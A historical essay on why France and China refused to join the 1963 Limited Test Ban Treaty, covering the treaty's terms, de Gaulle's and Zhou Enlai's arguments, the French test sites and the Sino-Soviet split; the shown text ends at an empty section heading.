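# The French and Chinese refusal of the 1963 nuclear test ban and what it shows about agreements between two powers

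## The 1963 test ban and the two states that refused it

The Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT) of 1963, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty or the Moscow Treaty, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it in Moscow in July 1963 and signed it on 5 August. By the time it took effect on 10 October, more than a hundred other governments had signed, but France and the People's Republic of China had not. France tested weapons in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Neither broke the treaty, because a treaty binds only the states that join it, and both were what international law calls third states. The LTBT is therefore an early and well-documented case of a wider problem, in which the leading powers agree to give something up while holdouts, states that have the same capability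 or soon will, stay outside the agreement.

### Why states test, and what a test leaves behind

For decades, the surest way for a government to find out whether its nuclear weapon worked was to explode one. Of the more than 2,000 tests since 1945, the great majority served either to prove new designs or to study the effects of the explosions on their surroundings, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. A test also demonstrates the weapon to other states. Frank Barnaby, then director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, thought that a new nuclear state would probably test openly to show a potential enemy what it had. He wrote this in a commentary on the 1963 treaty for Delcoigne and colleagues' *The Test Ban Treaty* (1973), a set of articles for the treaty's tenth anniversary.

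The yield of an explosion is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton (kt) is a thousand tonnes of TNT and a megaton (Mt) is a million. The first nuclear test, in New Mexico in July 1945, had a yield of 20 kt. According to the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing*, the American Bravo test of March 1954 reached 15 Mt and a Soviet test in 1961, the largest ever, reached about 50 Mt. Yields that large come from thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, in which a fission explosion (the splitting of heavy atoms) sets off the fusion of light ones.

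Fission leaves radioactive fragments, which are the main ingredient of fallout, the debris that returns to the ground. Where it lands depends a good deal on the height of the explosion. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), by the UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, reports that after a surface explosion, about half of the strontium-90, caesium-137, iodine-131 and similar substances comes down near the site or within a few thousand kilometres downwind, and the rest spreads through the atmosphere. After an airburst, all of it spreads through the atmosphere, which reduces fallout near the site but does not get rid of the debris. The committee counts an explosion as an airburst if it occurs above 55 × Y^0.4 metres, where Y is the yield in kilotons. This is roughly 180 metres for a 20 kt bomb and 870 metres for a 1 Mt bomb.

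For an underground test, engineers seal the device in a shaft or tunnel so that the rock holds the debris. If the seal works, the fallout is negligible compared with that of an atmospheric test. But the explosion can vent, releasing radioactive material at the surface, and the fallout can then be considerable. Barnaby held that nearly every underground test released some radioactive material.

Underground tests are also harder for outsiders to detect than atmospheric ones. An atmospheric test scatters evidence that other countries can collect from the air. A well-sealed underground test gives them little except seismic waves, which can look like those of a small earthquake and can leave even the size of the explosion uncertain. Our China Story's *China's last nuclear test* gives a yield of 5 kt for the Chinese test of 29 July 1996, while the seismological consortium IRIS estimated about 10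 kt from the magnitude of the shock.

### How a total ban became a partial one

Fallout made nuclear testing a public controversy. Bravo had almost twice the yield its designers expected, and its debris fell on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. France took part in the first talks on a ban, which began in May 1955 in a UN subcommittee with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada, according to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. From October 1958 the three states that then had nuclear weapons negotiated by themselves in Geneva, and they suspended testing from that November until September 1961. When a new committee of eighteen nations took up disarmament in 1962, France was a member but did not attend.

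The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated for years over a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how to check for underground ones. The Americans and British insisted on sending inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviets would accept no more than three visits a year, and the Americans would not go below seven. On 2 July 1963 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed banning tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could already monitor the other from outside its territory. His government had rejected the same arrangement when the Americans and British offered it the year before.

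The talks then moved quickly. The delegations met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled a text on 25 July, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American-Soviet confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Averell Harriman negotiated for the United States, Lord Hailsham for Britain and Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, for the Soviet Union. The United States and the Soviet Union mattered most. By Barnaby's count, they had exploded 304 and 164 devices respectively by the time of signature, against 23 for Britain. The US Senate consented to the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

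### What the treaty forbids and what it leaves open

The UK government's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1964) prints the full text of the LTBT, which has a preamble and five short articles. In the preamble, the three governments, called the "Original Parties", declare that they want to end all nuclear tests "for all time" and to end the radioactive contamination of the environment. The treaty itself stops well short of ending all tests.

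In Article I, the main provision, each party undertakes "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" any nuclear weapon test, or any other nuclear explosion, in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, at any place under its jurisdiction or control. The ban includes peaceful explosions, such as blasting out a harbour, because nobody could reliably tell these from weapon tests without further controls. On Barnaby's reading, it does not cover the use of nuclear weapons in war. Underground explosions remain lawful if they cause no radioactive debris to be present outside the territory of the state that carries them out. The article does not specify how much debris counts as a violation. When radioactivity from American and Soviet underground tests crossed a border in the following decade, the affected governments treated it as a technical breach and did not pursue it.

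The second paragraph of Article I requires each party to refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" a forbidden explosion anywhere. This covers help to states outside the treaty as well as to members, so after October 1963 the United States could not lawfully help France with an atmospheric test, and the Soviet Union could not lawfully help China with one. Help with an underground test stayed legal, as Barnaby pointed out, provided the debris stayed within the testing state's borders.

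Under Article II, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all three original parties, so each of those three has a veto. France and China would not have had one if they had joined. In 1988 six countries proposed turning the LTBT into a ban on all tests, and enough parties backed them to force a conference in January 1991, but the United States made clear that it would veto the amendment.

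Article III opens the treaty to all states at any time and brings it into force once the three original parties have ratified it, so no other state's refusal could delay it. Article IV gives the treaty unlimited duration but lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Article V makes the English and Russian texts equally authentic. The treaty has no article on inspection and creates no body to judge complaints, so each government relies on its own instruments to detect violations.

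### Who had signed by October 1963

The usual figures come from the lawyer Egon Schwelb, whose *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law* (1964) counted 105 signatories besides the original parties by 10 October 1963. It listed ten members of the United Nations that had not signed: Albania, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, Congo (Brazzaville), Cuba, Cyprus, France, Guinea, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. But Cyprus had signed on 8 August, as both the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963) and the UK government's *UK Depositary Status List* record, so the correct figures are 106 and nine. South Africa acceded on the day the treaty came into force. Of the UN members that had not signed, only France had exploded a nuclear device.

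China is not among the ten because the Republic of China, the government that had retreated to Taiwan in 1949, held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. The People's Republic in Beijing was not a member. The Taiwan government signed the LTBT in Washington on 23 August 1963, so a list of UN members shows "China" as a signatory. Britain recognized Beijing, and in a parliamentary answer of 18 November in Hansard (1963), the foreign secretary, R. A. Butler, listed China with France among the governments that had not signed. He mentioned separately a signature by the "Chinese Nationalist authorities in Formosa", as the British then called Taiwan. That signature did not restrain Beijing, which governed the mainland and was building the bomb there.

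The drafters had foreseen the difficulty over recognition. The LTBT has three depositaries, the governments that keep a treaty's papers, instead of one, and a government could sign in whichever of their capitals would receive it. Taiwan was one of thirteen governments that signed only in Washington, by Schwelb's count, and East Germany signed only in Moscow. The Soviet Union recognized Beijing, so Beijing could also have signed in Moscow, but it chose to stay out.

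### Where France and China stood

France had been testing for three and a half years when the treaty opened for signature. It exploded its first device on 13 February 1960 at Reggane in the Algerian Sahara, while the other three nuclear powers were observing a pause, and by August 1963 it had carried out eight tests, four in the atmosphere and four underground. So France already knew how to test underground, the one environment that the LTBT left open. In 1962 it had also created a test centre in French Polynesia, with firing sites on the atolls of Moruroa and Fangataufa, and it later resumed atmospheric testing there. *30 years for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2026), an exhibition by the French atomic energy commission (CEA), lists 46 atmospheric tests in Polynesia from 1966 to 1974 and 147 underground ones from 1975 to 1996. Including the 17 in Algeria, France carried out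 210 tests.

China had not yet tested a nuclear weapon when the treaty was signed in Moscow. It exploded its first device fourteen months later, on 16 October 1964, at Lop Nur in the western region of Xinjiang. If China had signed and kept to the treaty, it would have had to test even that first device underground. China carried out 45 tests, 23 of them in the atmosphere, so France and China together made 69 atmospheric tests after the LTBT came into force.

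China began nuclear testing after France but developed the hydrogen bomb sooner. It tested the principle on 28 December 1966 and exploded a full hydrogen bomb in 1967, three years after its first nuclear test, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *China conducted its first nuclear test*. France took eight years from its first test. Its first two-stage thermonuclear device, Canopus, hung from a balloon over Fangataufa and yielded 2.6 Mt, the most of any French atmospheric test, according to the test catalogue Sonicbomb. No state has acknowledged an atmospheric test since China's on 16 October 1980, which the Federation of American Scientists lists as the last to date.

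| | France | China |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 13 February 1960 | 16 October 1964 |
| First thermonuclear test | 24 August 1968 | 1967 (test of the principle, 28 December 1966) |
| Last atmospheric test | 1974 | 16 October 1980 |
| Last declared test of any kind | 27 January 1996 | 29 July 1996 |

The final French explosion, underground in Polynesia, had a yield of 120 kt, six times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to CTBTO's *Fifteenth anniversary of France's last nuclear test*. China's last declared test was in 1996, but American officials suspect that it has tested in secret since then. They have raised the matter with Beijing in confidential talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). China's state-run press maintains that the country has kept its moratorium for thirty years, as in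 China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026).

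## The French case for refusing

On 29 July 1963, four days after negotiators in Moscow initialled the treaty, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, said at the Élysée Palace that France would not sign it. Time's *Cold War* reported that he had memorized his replies to questions submitted in advance. He found it satisfactory that the three powers had decided to stop some of their tests, but said this did nothing about the threat that the American and Soviet arsenals posed to the world. On 7 October the foreign ministry sent every French diplomatic post a circular defending the decision more fully. CVCE's *Dépêche circulaire du Quai d'Orsay sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (2014) reproduces the circular.

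At its strongest, de Gaulle's argument was that a treaty that neither destroys, limits nor inspects any weapon is not disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union had exploded hundreds of devices, and the Americans admitted to owning "tens of thousands" of warheads. Both countries could therefore do without open-air tests while they went on improving their weapons underground. France had carried out only eight tests and could not do without them. Most of the other signatories had no means of testing, so they gave up nothing by signing. De Gaulle later compared this to "asking someone not to swim across the Channel" (quoted in Time's *France*). He also argued that a country that others could annihilate had to have its own means of defence.

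De Gaulle had taken this position well before the treaty existed. He made most of the same points at a press conference in April 1961, which CVCE's *Press conference held by Charles de Gaulle* (2012) prints in English. He stated the position more exactly in a letter to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, on 6 February 1962. The French foreign minister, Couve de Murville, forwarded the text to his ambassador in Washington in *Télégramme de Maurice Couve de Murville à Hervé Alphand*. De Gaulle wrote that France would support any measure leading to the controlled destruction of all existing bombs and the machines that carried them. It would not join a test ban that left the huge arsenals in place ("you know why", he added), though he did not mind if the other three nuclear powers bound themselves.

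In that letter he rejected a ban on all tests, which would have gone further than the LTBT. The foreign ministry complained in 1963 that the treaty still allowed underground explosions. That gap was real, but closing it would not have brought France in.

### How well the premises hold

Nobody seriously disputed that the LTBT left existing nuclear arsenals intact. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, argues that the treaty even helped the superpowers develop weapons, because it made underground testing routine. The usual reply in 1963 was that the treaty was a first step. Khrushchev hoped it would begin a gradual settlement of the Cold War, according to The Press' *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France* (1963). Hansard records that the MP Arthur Henderson suggested to Macmillan in the House of Commons on 1 August that France could make "a notable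 contribution" by signing, since the aim was to reduce tension between East and West.

De Gaulle did not see the next steps as a benefit. The Soviets were already discussing a non-aggression agreement between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and he complained that they were doing so with the "Anglo-Saxons" and without the Europeans. Time reported that he recalled the Yalta conference of 1945, which in his view had settled the fate of Eastern Europe, and refused on France's behalf to accept an arrangement made "above her head". The disagreement was partly about whose safety counted. A calmer relationship between Washington and Moscow lowered the risk of a world war but could also lead to bargains about Europe in which France had no part.

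The treaty would have preserved the American and Soviet lead over France, or might even have widened it, but it would not have frozen the two countries' arsenals. The foreign ministry said the treaty's most obvious effect was to "crystallize" those arsenals at their existing level, yet in the same circular it complained that the treaty let both countries enlarge their stocks and perfect their weapons.

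De Gaulle had also exaggerated how little the leading nuclear powers still needed to test. In April 1961, while the three powers were observing their pause, he declared that they no longer needed tests and were competing mainly over missiles and other means of delivery. The Soviet Union resumed testing less than five months later, and the United States began a new series in April 1962. The ministry noted in its circular that Kennedy meant to keep the test base at Johnston Island in the Pacific ready for use, and took this as proof that the treaty was precarious. Kennedy's plan is equally good evidence that the Americans thought they might still gain something from atmospheric testing, and so were giving something up under the treaty.

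The joke about Channel swimmers fairly described most of the signatories. Time listed 28 governments that had agreed to sign by early August and thought that all but a handful would never have nuclear weapons. But the list included India, as well as Israel, which the magazine described as already working on a bomb, and a government in that position was accepting a real restriction.

As an alternative, de Gaulle proposed that the four nuclear powers meet to discuss practical measures such as dismantling the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. France had been making this proposal at the United Nations since 1959, when its delegate Jules Moch argued for it. The ministry reasoned that disarmament should start with the vehicles because there were now too many warheads to track them all down. At the same time, governments would convert substantial quantities of their fissile material to peaceful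 uses.

Time judged that de Gaulle knew the proposal had almost no chance of being carried out. France would also have given up very little at first, because its nuclear bombers did not enter service until 1964. But the proposal was four years old by then, so he had not invented it to get out of signing. In the letter to Macmillan, he also dismissed the new eighteen-nation disarmament committee as demagogic and irresponsible, and asked for talks among the powers "directly interested", by which he meant the three original parties and France.

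### The argument from independence

De Gaulle told the press conference that if France disbanded its small nuclear force, "her own security and her own independence would never more belong to her". Pierre Messmer, his minister for the armed forces, said years later in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that de Gaulle believed no country was independent unless it controlled the command of its own forces.

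This position grew out of doubt that the United States would protect its allies against a nuclear threat. The Americans had abandoned Britain and France in the face of nuclear threats during the Suez crisis of 1956, and the historian Yannick Pincé told a parliamentary inquiry that this was one reason for an independent French programme (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). The Soviet Union then acquired missiles that could reach American cities. This raised the question of whether the United States would risk New York to defend Munich, as Garret Martin, a historian of de Gaulle's foreign policy, puts it in *Garret Martin's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). In the early 1960s Washington also moved from a strategy of massive nuclear retaliation to "flexible response", under which it would answer a Soviet attack in proportion and use nuclear weapons only in desperation.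 To many Europeans this looked like a retreat from the American guarantee.

De Gaulle thought France needed only enough weapons to make the damage from a counterstrike outweigh anything an attacker could gain, not an arsenal to match the Soviet Union's. He called this deterrence of the strong by the weak. According to Martin, he also valued the bomb for its own sake, as a mark of rank. On 14 January 1963 de Gaulle vetoed Britain's entry into the European Economic Community and rejected an American plan to merge the French nuclear force, the *force de frappe*, into a multilateral one. Martin, in *Untying the Gaullian Knot*, reads both refusals as the start of a campaign to make France a great power again and to loosen the division of the world into two blocs. He was therefore unlikely to sign a test ban arranged by the leaders of those blocs six months later.

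The Americans replied that small nuclear forces were expensive, soon obsolete and too weak to guarantee anything. Kennedy hinted that he might supply technology that would spare France further tests, but de Gaulle did not want to owe his deterrent to anyone. One of his ministers asked the Council of Europe to support a European deterrent built on the French force, but Time reported that most members voted against it. In France, every party except the Gaullists opposed the force. In opinion polls, support for it fell from 37 to 23 per cent between 1959 and 1967, while opposition rose from 38 to 50 per cent. Pincé points out that these figures track de Gaulle's popularity, and concludes that the French objected more to de Gaulle's foreign policy than to the bomb.

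None of this answers the question about New York and Munich, which no American promise could settle. The French have a more awkward problem, because almost any threatened state could make the same argument. The foreign ministry answered in its circular that France could not stop a country that was determined and able to build a bomb, and that few countries had the technology and the money. The ministry was predicting how many states would follow the French example, and gave no reason why they should not.

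### Why France wanted the open air

In the summer of 1963 France was about a year from having a usable nuclear weapon, the AN-11, a fission bomb for the supersonic Mirage IV bomber. *The Major Decisions That Led to the French Nuclear Tests*, a French government account in English, traces the bomber's weapons to the devices that France exploded above ground in the Sahara in 1960 and 1961. The government also planned a medium-yield weapon for when the bomber began to lose its value, and a missile warhead for submarines. France had no thermonuclear weapon and would not test one until 1968.

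France had nevertheless given up atmospheric testing in April 1961, under pressure from abroad. In November 1959, before the first French explosion, twenty African and Asian states proposed a UN resolution asking countries with nuclear programmes to observe the pause in testing. Ghana's leader, Kwame Nkrumah, spoke of "nuclear imperialism" in 1960. De Gaulle complained that nobody had protested like this against the other powers' 120 or more tests. But in June 1960 his government chose a granite massif in the Hoggar, in the southern Algerian Sahara, as an underground site. Engineers there dug tunnels about a kilometre long that curled like a snail's shell, so that the explosion would seal the tunnel.

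The first tunnel test, Agate, took place on 7 November 1961. The second, Béryl, on 1 May 1962, leaked a large amount of radioactivity and exposed two ministers, including Messmer. France carried out eleven more tests in the Hoggar, and according to the government, the underground series supplied the information it needed to continue the weapons programme.

But larger explosions need more rock, and sounder rock, to contain them. The historian Jean-Marc Regnault described a document on this problem to the same inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 10*, 2025). It records a defence meeting of 12 November 1958, fifteen months before the first French test. Those present concluded that the Sahara was unsuitable for high-yield tests, because explosions in the air could contaminate the rest of Africa and the rock at the Hoggar site was too fragile for large explosions in tunnels. Francis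 Perrin, the scientific head of the CEA, suggested going to the Pacific or to the Kerguelen Islands in the southern Indian Ocean. The reason given about the Hoggar may partly reflect hindsight, since Dominique Mongin, who testified beside Pincé and also works as a historian for the CEA's military division, dates the choice of that site to 1960.

France also wanted to learn as much as possible from each explosion because it had little fissile material. *Rapport d'information* (Monteil, Boulangé and colleagues, 1966) described the new Pacific site for the French Senate after a visit. Two recording bunkers were under construction at Moruroa, each with about 45,000 tonnes of concrete. The report also listed observation towers around the atoll and aircraft that would collect samples from the radioactive cloud. At the Hoggar site, by contrast, the plan was to drill for samples of radioactive lava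 several weeks after each test.

These are good reasons for a country with France's sites and experience in 1963, but they do not show that a hydrogen bomb must always be tested in the open air, or apply to the whole programme. The senators reported that the Pacific tests would begin with pure fission devices of moderate yield, for missile warheads and tactical weapons, before moving on to fusion. France had been testing fission devices underground since 1961. From 1975, when it already had the hydrogen bomb, it did all its testing beneath the same two Pacific atolls.

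### From Algeria to Polynesia

France would soon have needed a new test site even without the problem of high yields. The Évian agreements of March 1962, which ended the Algerian war, let it keep its installations in the Sahara only until 1 July 1967. France had considered Corsica for underground tests in 1960, but the islanders objected. On 27 July 1962 the Defence Council, which de Gaulle chaired, chose the Polynesian atolls of Moruroa and Fangataufa, as the Sénat recounts. Both were uninhabited French territory about 1,200 kilometres from Tahiti.

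Historians disagree about when France chose Polynesia for its tests, but the dates they give all fall before the Moscow negotiations began, so the move was not a response to the treaty. General Charles Ailleret, who directed the early tests, considered sites there in January 1957 but found them too remote. France had no aircraft that could carry the parts of a device so far, and Tahiti had no international airport until 1961. Regnault believes that the government had in effect decided by 1958 and built the airport with the tests in mind. Other historians place the decision in 1961 or 1962. One of them, Renaud Meltz, told the Assemblée nationale that the airport was originally meant for tourists.

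In its circular the foreign ministry assured other governments that the tests would be harmless. It argued that France had every reason to be careful, with 30,000 of its own nationals living in Polynesia, and that France had chosen a far more isolated place than the British, who had tested about 100 kilometres from the Australian town of Watson. The site was indeed isolated, but the ministry was more confident than French knowledge justified. According to Regnault, nobody had studied how to test in a humid tropical climate before de Gaulle made the decision. Meltz found that before Aldébaran, the first Polynesian test, the general in charge was almost certain that no fallout would reach the inhabited Gambier Islands, but it did. He had already rejected the shelters that the government's safety commission recommended, and he then decided against evacuating the islanders.

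### Principle and programme

The argument that France refused on principle rests on de Gaulle's consistency. He gave the same reasons in 1961, 1962 and 1963, applied them to a total ban as well as a partial one, and did not ask the other powers to keep testing. But the weapons programme predated his arguments for it, since French governments had decided to build nuclear weapons in December 1954 and ordered preparations for a test in April 1958, shortly before he returned to power. Pincé explains the refusal mainly in terms of the programme, arguing that France and China saw the treaty as part of an effort to keep new countries from acquiring nuclear weapons and judged that it discriminated against them.

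Signing in 1963 would have been especially damaging to the French weapons programme because of the stage it had reached. France had already begun paying for the Pacific centre. It spent a billion francs on the centre by the end of 1964 and planned to spend another three billion by 1970. If France had signed, it could not have used the centre for the tests it planned, and it would still have had no hydrogen bomb when it lost its underground site in Algeria in 1967.

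De Gaulle wanted a French force for the sake of independence, but France probably refused the treaty because its programme was unfinished. Later events support this. In 1996 France signed a ban on all nuclear explosions while the other powers still had large arsenals, which de Gaulle had told Macmillan it would never do. By then it had completed a last series of tests and had a simulation programme to replace them. Mongin thinks the simulation programme made the signature possible.

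## The Chinese case for refusing

China announced its refusal on 31 July 1963, two days after de Gaulle's press conference, and in far harsher language. De Gaulle had welcomed the halt to some tests, but the Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and said it was unthinkable that China would join. Taiwan Review's *News from the Mainland* (1963) quotes the statement at length. The magazine represented the rival government in Taipei and described Beijing's position as "haughty and irrational", but the charges it reports match those Chinese officials made elsewhere that summer.

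### The charges against the treaty

China's central charge was that the three nuclear powers wanted to consolidate their monopoly. Beijing had some grounds for this. When the United States and Britain put forward their draft treaties in August 1962, they said a ban would make it easier to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to new countries. Two weeks later the Chinese party newspaper, People's Daily, concluded that Washington was "anxious to tie China's hands" (quoted in Clemens 1965, *Moscow and Arms Control*). In August 1963 the State Department denied colluding with Moscow to keep China from acquiring the bomb (NZPA-Reuter, *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*). Each government had its own reasons for not wanting a Chinese bomb, so they hardly needed to collude.

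Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, overstated how much the treaty protected the nuclear monopoly. He told a visiting Kenyan delegation on 5 September that countries that signed had no right to possess nuclear weapons, according to the Wilson Center's *Zhou Enlai’s Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation (Excerpt)* (1963). A signatory could still build a bomb and test it underground, though that was a harder way to begin.

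China also objected that the treaty did not restrict underground testing or the production, stockpiling and use of nuclear weapons. This was true, and Zhou could point to three American underground tests in the month after the signing. But he went too far in saying that the treaty "legitimized" these activities and that signatories could no longer oppose them. The activities had been just as lawful before, and no article of the treaty stops a party from objecting to them.

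On this point, the Chinese statement of 31 July cited the Soviet delegate Vasily Kuznetsov, who had told the Geneva disarmament conference in August 1962 that a partial ban would legalize underground tests and so give the West a one-sided military advantage. Khrushchev had made similar remarks in September 1961. According to the CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963), Moscow answered on 3 August that science was moving so fast that yesterday's unacceptable proposal might be useful today. This answer addressed the charge of inconsistency but not Kuznetsov's argument about military advantage.

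The Chinese also argued that the treaty restricted the countries that lived under nuclear threat. On 7 August Wang Bingnan, the Chinese ambassador in Warsaw, told his American counterpart, John Cabot, that the United States had fortified Guam, stationed units with nuclear weapons in Korea and Taiwan, and sent nuclear-armed carriers and submarines into the Pacific. American weapons, he said, now covered China's eastern and southern flanks. The danger was real, since officials in Washington did consider using force against the Chinese nuclear programme. Zhou added that the great powers could give up atmospheric tests because they already had the essential data. De Gaulle had made the same point, but it applied more strongly to China, which had not yet tested a nuclear weapon.

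Moscow replied that its own nuclear weapons protected China. At an anti-nuclear conference in Hiroshima in early August, a Chinese delegate called this claim an insult and said that China could not trust the Soviets to honour the 1950 alliance. A week later, Zhou privately told Pakistan's ambassador that the alliance would come into effect if the United States attacked, whatever Khrushchev personally wanted. He may have been trying to reassure Pakistan, but his remark does not fit China's public claim that it stood alone.

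Finally, the Chinese, who had no say in writing the LTBT, complained that a few powers had settled a question that concerned everyone. Wang told Cabot that nobody could settle a major international question without China, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963). He took particular offence at a speech in which Kennedy had sorted countries into stable and unstable, responsible and irresponsible.

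Taiwan's signature gave Beijing one more reason to stay out. On 30 August *People's Daily* argued that signing would have led China into a "two Chinas" trap, with both governments as parties to the same treaty. The newspaper was defending a decision already a month old, so this cannot have been the original reason.

### The counterproposal

The Chinese government put forward an alternative that went much further than the LTBT. Peking Review (1963) printed it in a letter that Zhou sent to the world's heads of government on 2 August. Every country would undertake not to use, export, import, make, test or stockpile nuclear weapons. Those that had them would destroy them, along with the missiles and aircraft that carried them, and would close their weapons laboratories, test sites and factories. Governments would begin with four measures:

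- They would dismantle all military bases on foreign soil and bring home any nuclear weapons kept abroad.
- They would set up nuclear-weapon-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America, and Asia and the Pacific. The last zone would include the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan.
- They would stop exporting and importing nuclear weapons and the technical data for making them.
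- They would end all nuclear tests, including underground ones.

The heads of government of every country would hold a conference to discuss the whole plan. The Americans dismissed it as "sweeping and unrealistic", and the Soviets dismissed it as propaganda.

Taken literally, China's proposal was a real offer, because an end to all tests would have stopped the first Chinese explosion and the zone in Asia and the Pacific would have covered China. According to Sinha's *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* (1964), an internal paper of the Indian foreign ministry, Beijing had called for such a zone since 1958 but had not promised to give up developing its own weapons.

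There is better evidence, however, that the Chinese leaders did not expect anyone to accept the plan. It had no provision for inspection, and Cabot told Wang that general disarmament was impossible without it. It also called for the Americans to abandon their bases around the world early on, while China had no nuclear weapons to bring home. On 12 August the foreign minister, Chen Yi, told Pakistan's ambassador what Washington would have to do to improve relations, including returning Taiwan and removing its bases. He said it "would be impressive" if Pakistan could talk the Americans into that.

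The Chinese had also decided long before to build a bomb. *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* (1965) recounts that Chen told German journalists so in May 1958. On 26 July 1963, five days before the government's statement, the senior official Guo Moruo said publicly that someone would soon break the nuclear monopoly. In November 1964, five weeks after China's first test, People's Daily ruled out joining even a treaty that covered underground explosions. So China was not offering the fourth measure by itself.

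Sinha concluded that the plan was a manoeuvre to defeat the LTBT and to justify a Chinese bomb in advance. He was writing for a government that had lost a border war to China in 1962, and he was inclined to distrust Chinese motives. But he could cite Chen, who told Japanese journalists in October 1963 that, apart from defence, China needed nuclear weapons as "a mark of a first-class power".

China does seem to have been sincere about one part of the plan, the nuclear-free zone in Asia and the Pacific. In Warsaw, Wang privately gave Cabot a draft joint announcement in which the two governments would propose the zone and the United States would withdraw its bases and nuclear weapons from the areas around China. Wang was eager enough for an answer that he asked for an earlier date for the next meeting. Beijing surely wanted the American weapons gone, even if it had little hope of this. The rest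 of the plan let China go on building a bomb while claiming to stand for more disarmament than anyone else. On the day of the first test, the government argued in a statement reproduced by the Wilson Center (1964) that China would not have needed nuclear weapons if the world had accepted complete prohibition.

### The break with Moscow

The Chinese directed much of their anger at the Soviet Union, which had helped them towards the bomb and then stopped. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, use Chinese and Russian archives to trace this help, which they attribute to Khrushchev's troubles at home. He had just defeated rivals in the Soviet leadership in June 1957 and wanted Mao Zedong's support, which Mao promptly gave. On 15 October the two countries signed an agreement on new technology for national defence. Soviet specialists went on to help China with uranium enrichment,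 plutonium, warhead design and missiles, and Moscow promised a model atomic bomb for teaching. Clemens, writing in 1965 without access to the archives, doubted that the Soviets had ever clearly promised a bomb, but the later evidence favours the Chinese account.

Khrushchev was also pursuing a test ban. In his *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai* (1958), he asked the Chinese to support a halt to testing, and the two aims were still compatible then. That summer, however, China shelled Jinmen, a Taiwanese-held island off its coast, without consulting Moscow. Shen and Xia argue that this persuaded Khrushchev that Mao was too belligerent to be trusted with nuclear weapons. China's failure to hand over a captured American Sidewinder missile made matters worse.

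The Soviet refusal came in a letter of 20 June 1959, which a Soviet diplomat delivered to Zhou six days later. The Wilson Center's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959) gives the text in English. A Chinese minister had asked for a sample bomb and design data while negotiators in Geneva were drafting a test ban. The Soviet leaders wrote that the talks might collapse if the West found out. They offered to keep helping China build its nuclear industry. They said China would need at least two years to produce fissile material, and the two parties could decide about the bomb after that. They also warned that once a ban on all tests existed, a Chinese test would give the West grounds to abandon it. Moscow had thus told Beijing four years before the LTBT that a test ban and a Chinese bomb were hard to reconcile.

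The Chinese made the affair public on 15 August 1963. They said that the Soviets had torn up the 1957 agreement as a gift for Khrushchev to take to President Eisenhower in September 1959. This is unfair, because the letter postponed the help instead of cancelling it and, as Clemens points out, nobody had yet arranged Khrushchev's visit. But the Soviet leaders had put their talks with the West ahead of their promise to China, and the postponement became permanent. The last Soviet nuclear specialists left in August 1960. According to Shen and Xia, their departure delayed many projects for lack of equipment, designs or expertise, but may only have strengthened Mao's determination. China had also gained a workforce by then. Its main physics institute had about 60 nuclear physicists in May 1957 and 6,000 by the end of 1959.

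By the Chinese account, Moscow told Beijing in August 1962 that it had agreed to an American proposal under which the nuclear powers would not pass on nuclear weapons and other countries would not make them. China answered with three memoranda, the last on 6 June 1963. The Chinese wrote that the Soviet Union was free to bind itself but could not take on an obligation for China. They also said they would not tolerate a treaty that deprived them of the means to resist American nuclear threats. If the account is accurate, Beijing had decided to refuse before the negotiators met in Moscow.

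A Chinese party delegation was in Moscow when the test ban talks opened there on 15 July. Deng Xiaoping had led it there on 5 July to discuss the quarrel between the Chinese and Soviet parties, and those discussions collapsed on 20 July. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes a telegram of 18 July from Harriman, the American negotiator, who judged that Khrushchev's "first preoccupation" in seeking the treaty was his battle with the Chinese Communists. The Chinese press drew the same conclusion. People's Daily published a photograph of Khrushchev embracing Harriman, and on 3 August it described the treaty as an alliance of the United States and the Soviet Union against China.

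Khrushchev told Harriman that it would be "a long, long time" before China had a nuclear capability of any importance. In August his government predicted that two or three bombs would solve nothing for China and exhaust its economy, according to NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*. China tested its first device the following year. The Sino-Soviet quarrel explains the tone of the Chinese refusal more than the refusal itself, since Mao had wanted a bomb while the two countries were still on good terms.

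### Lobbying other governments

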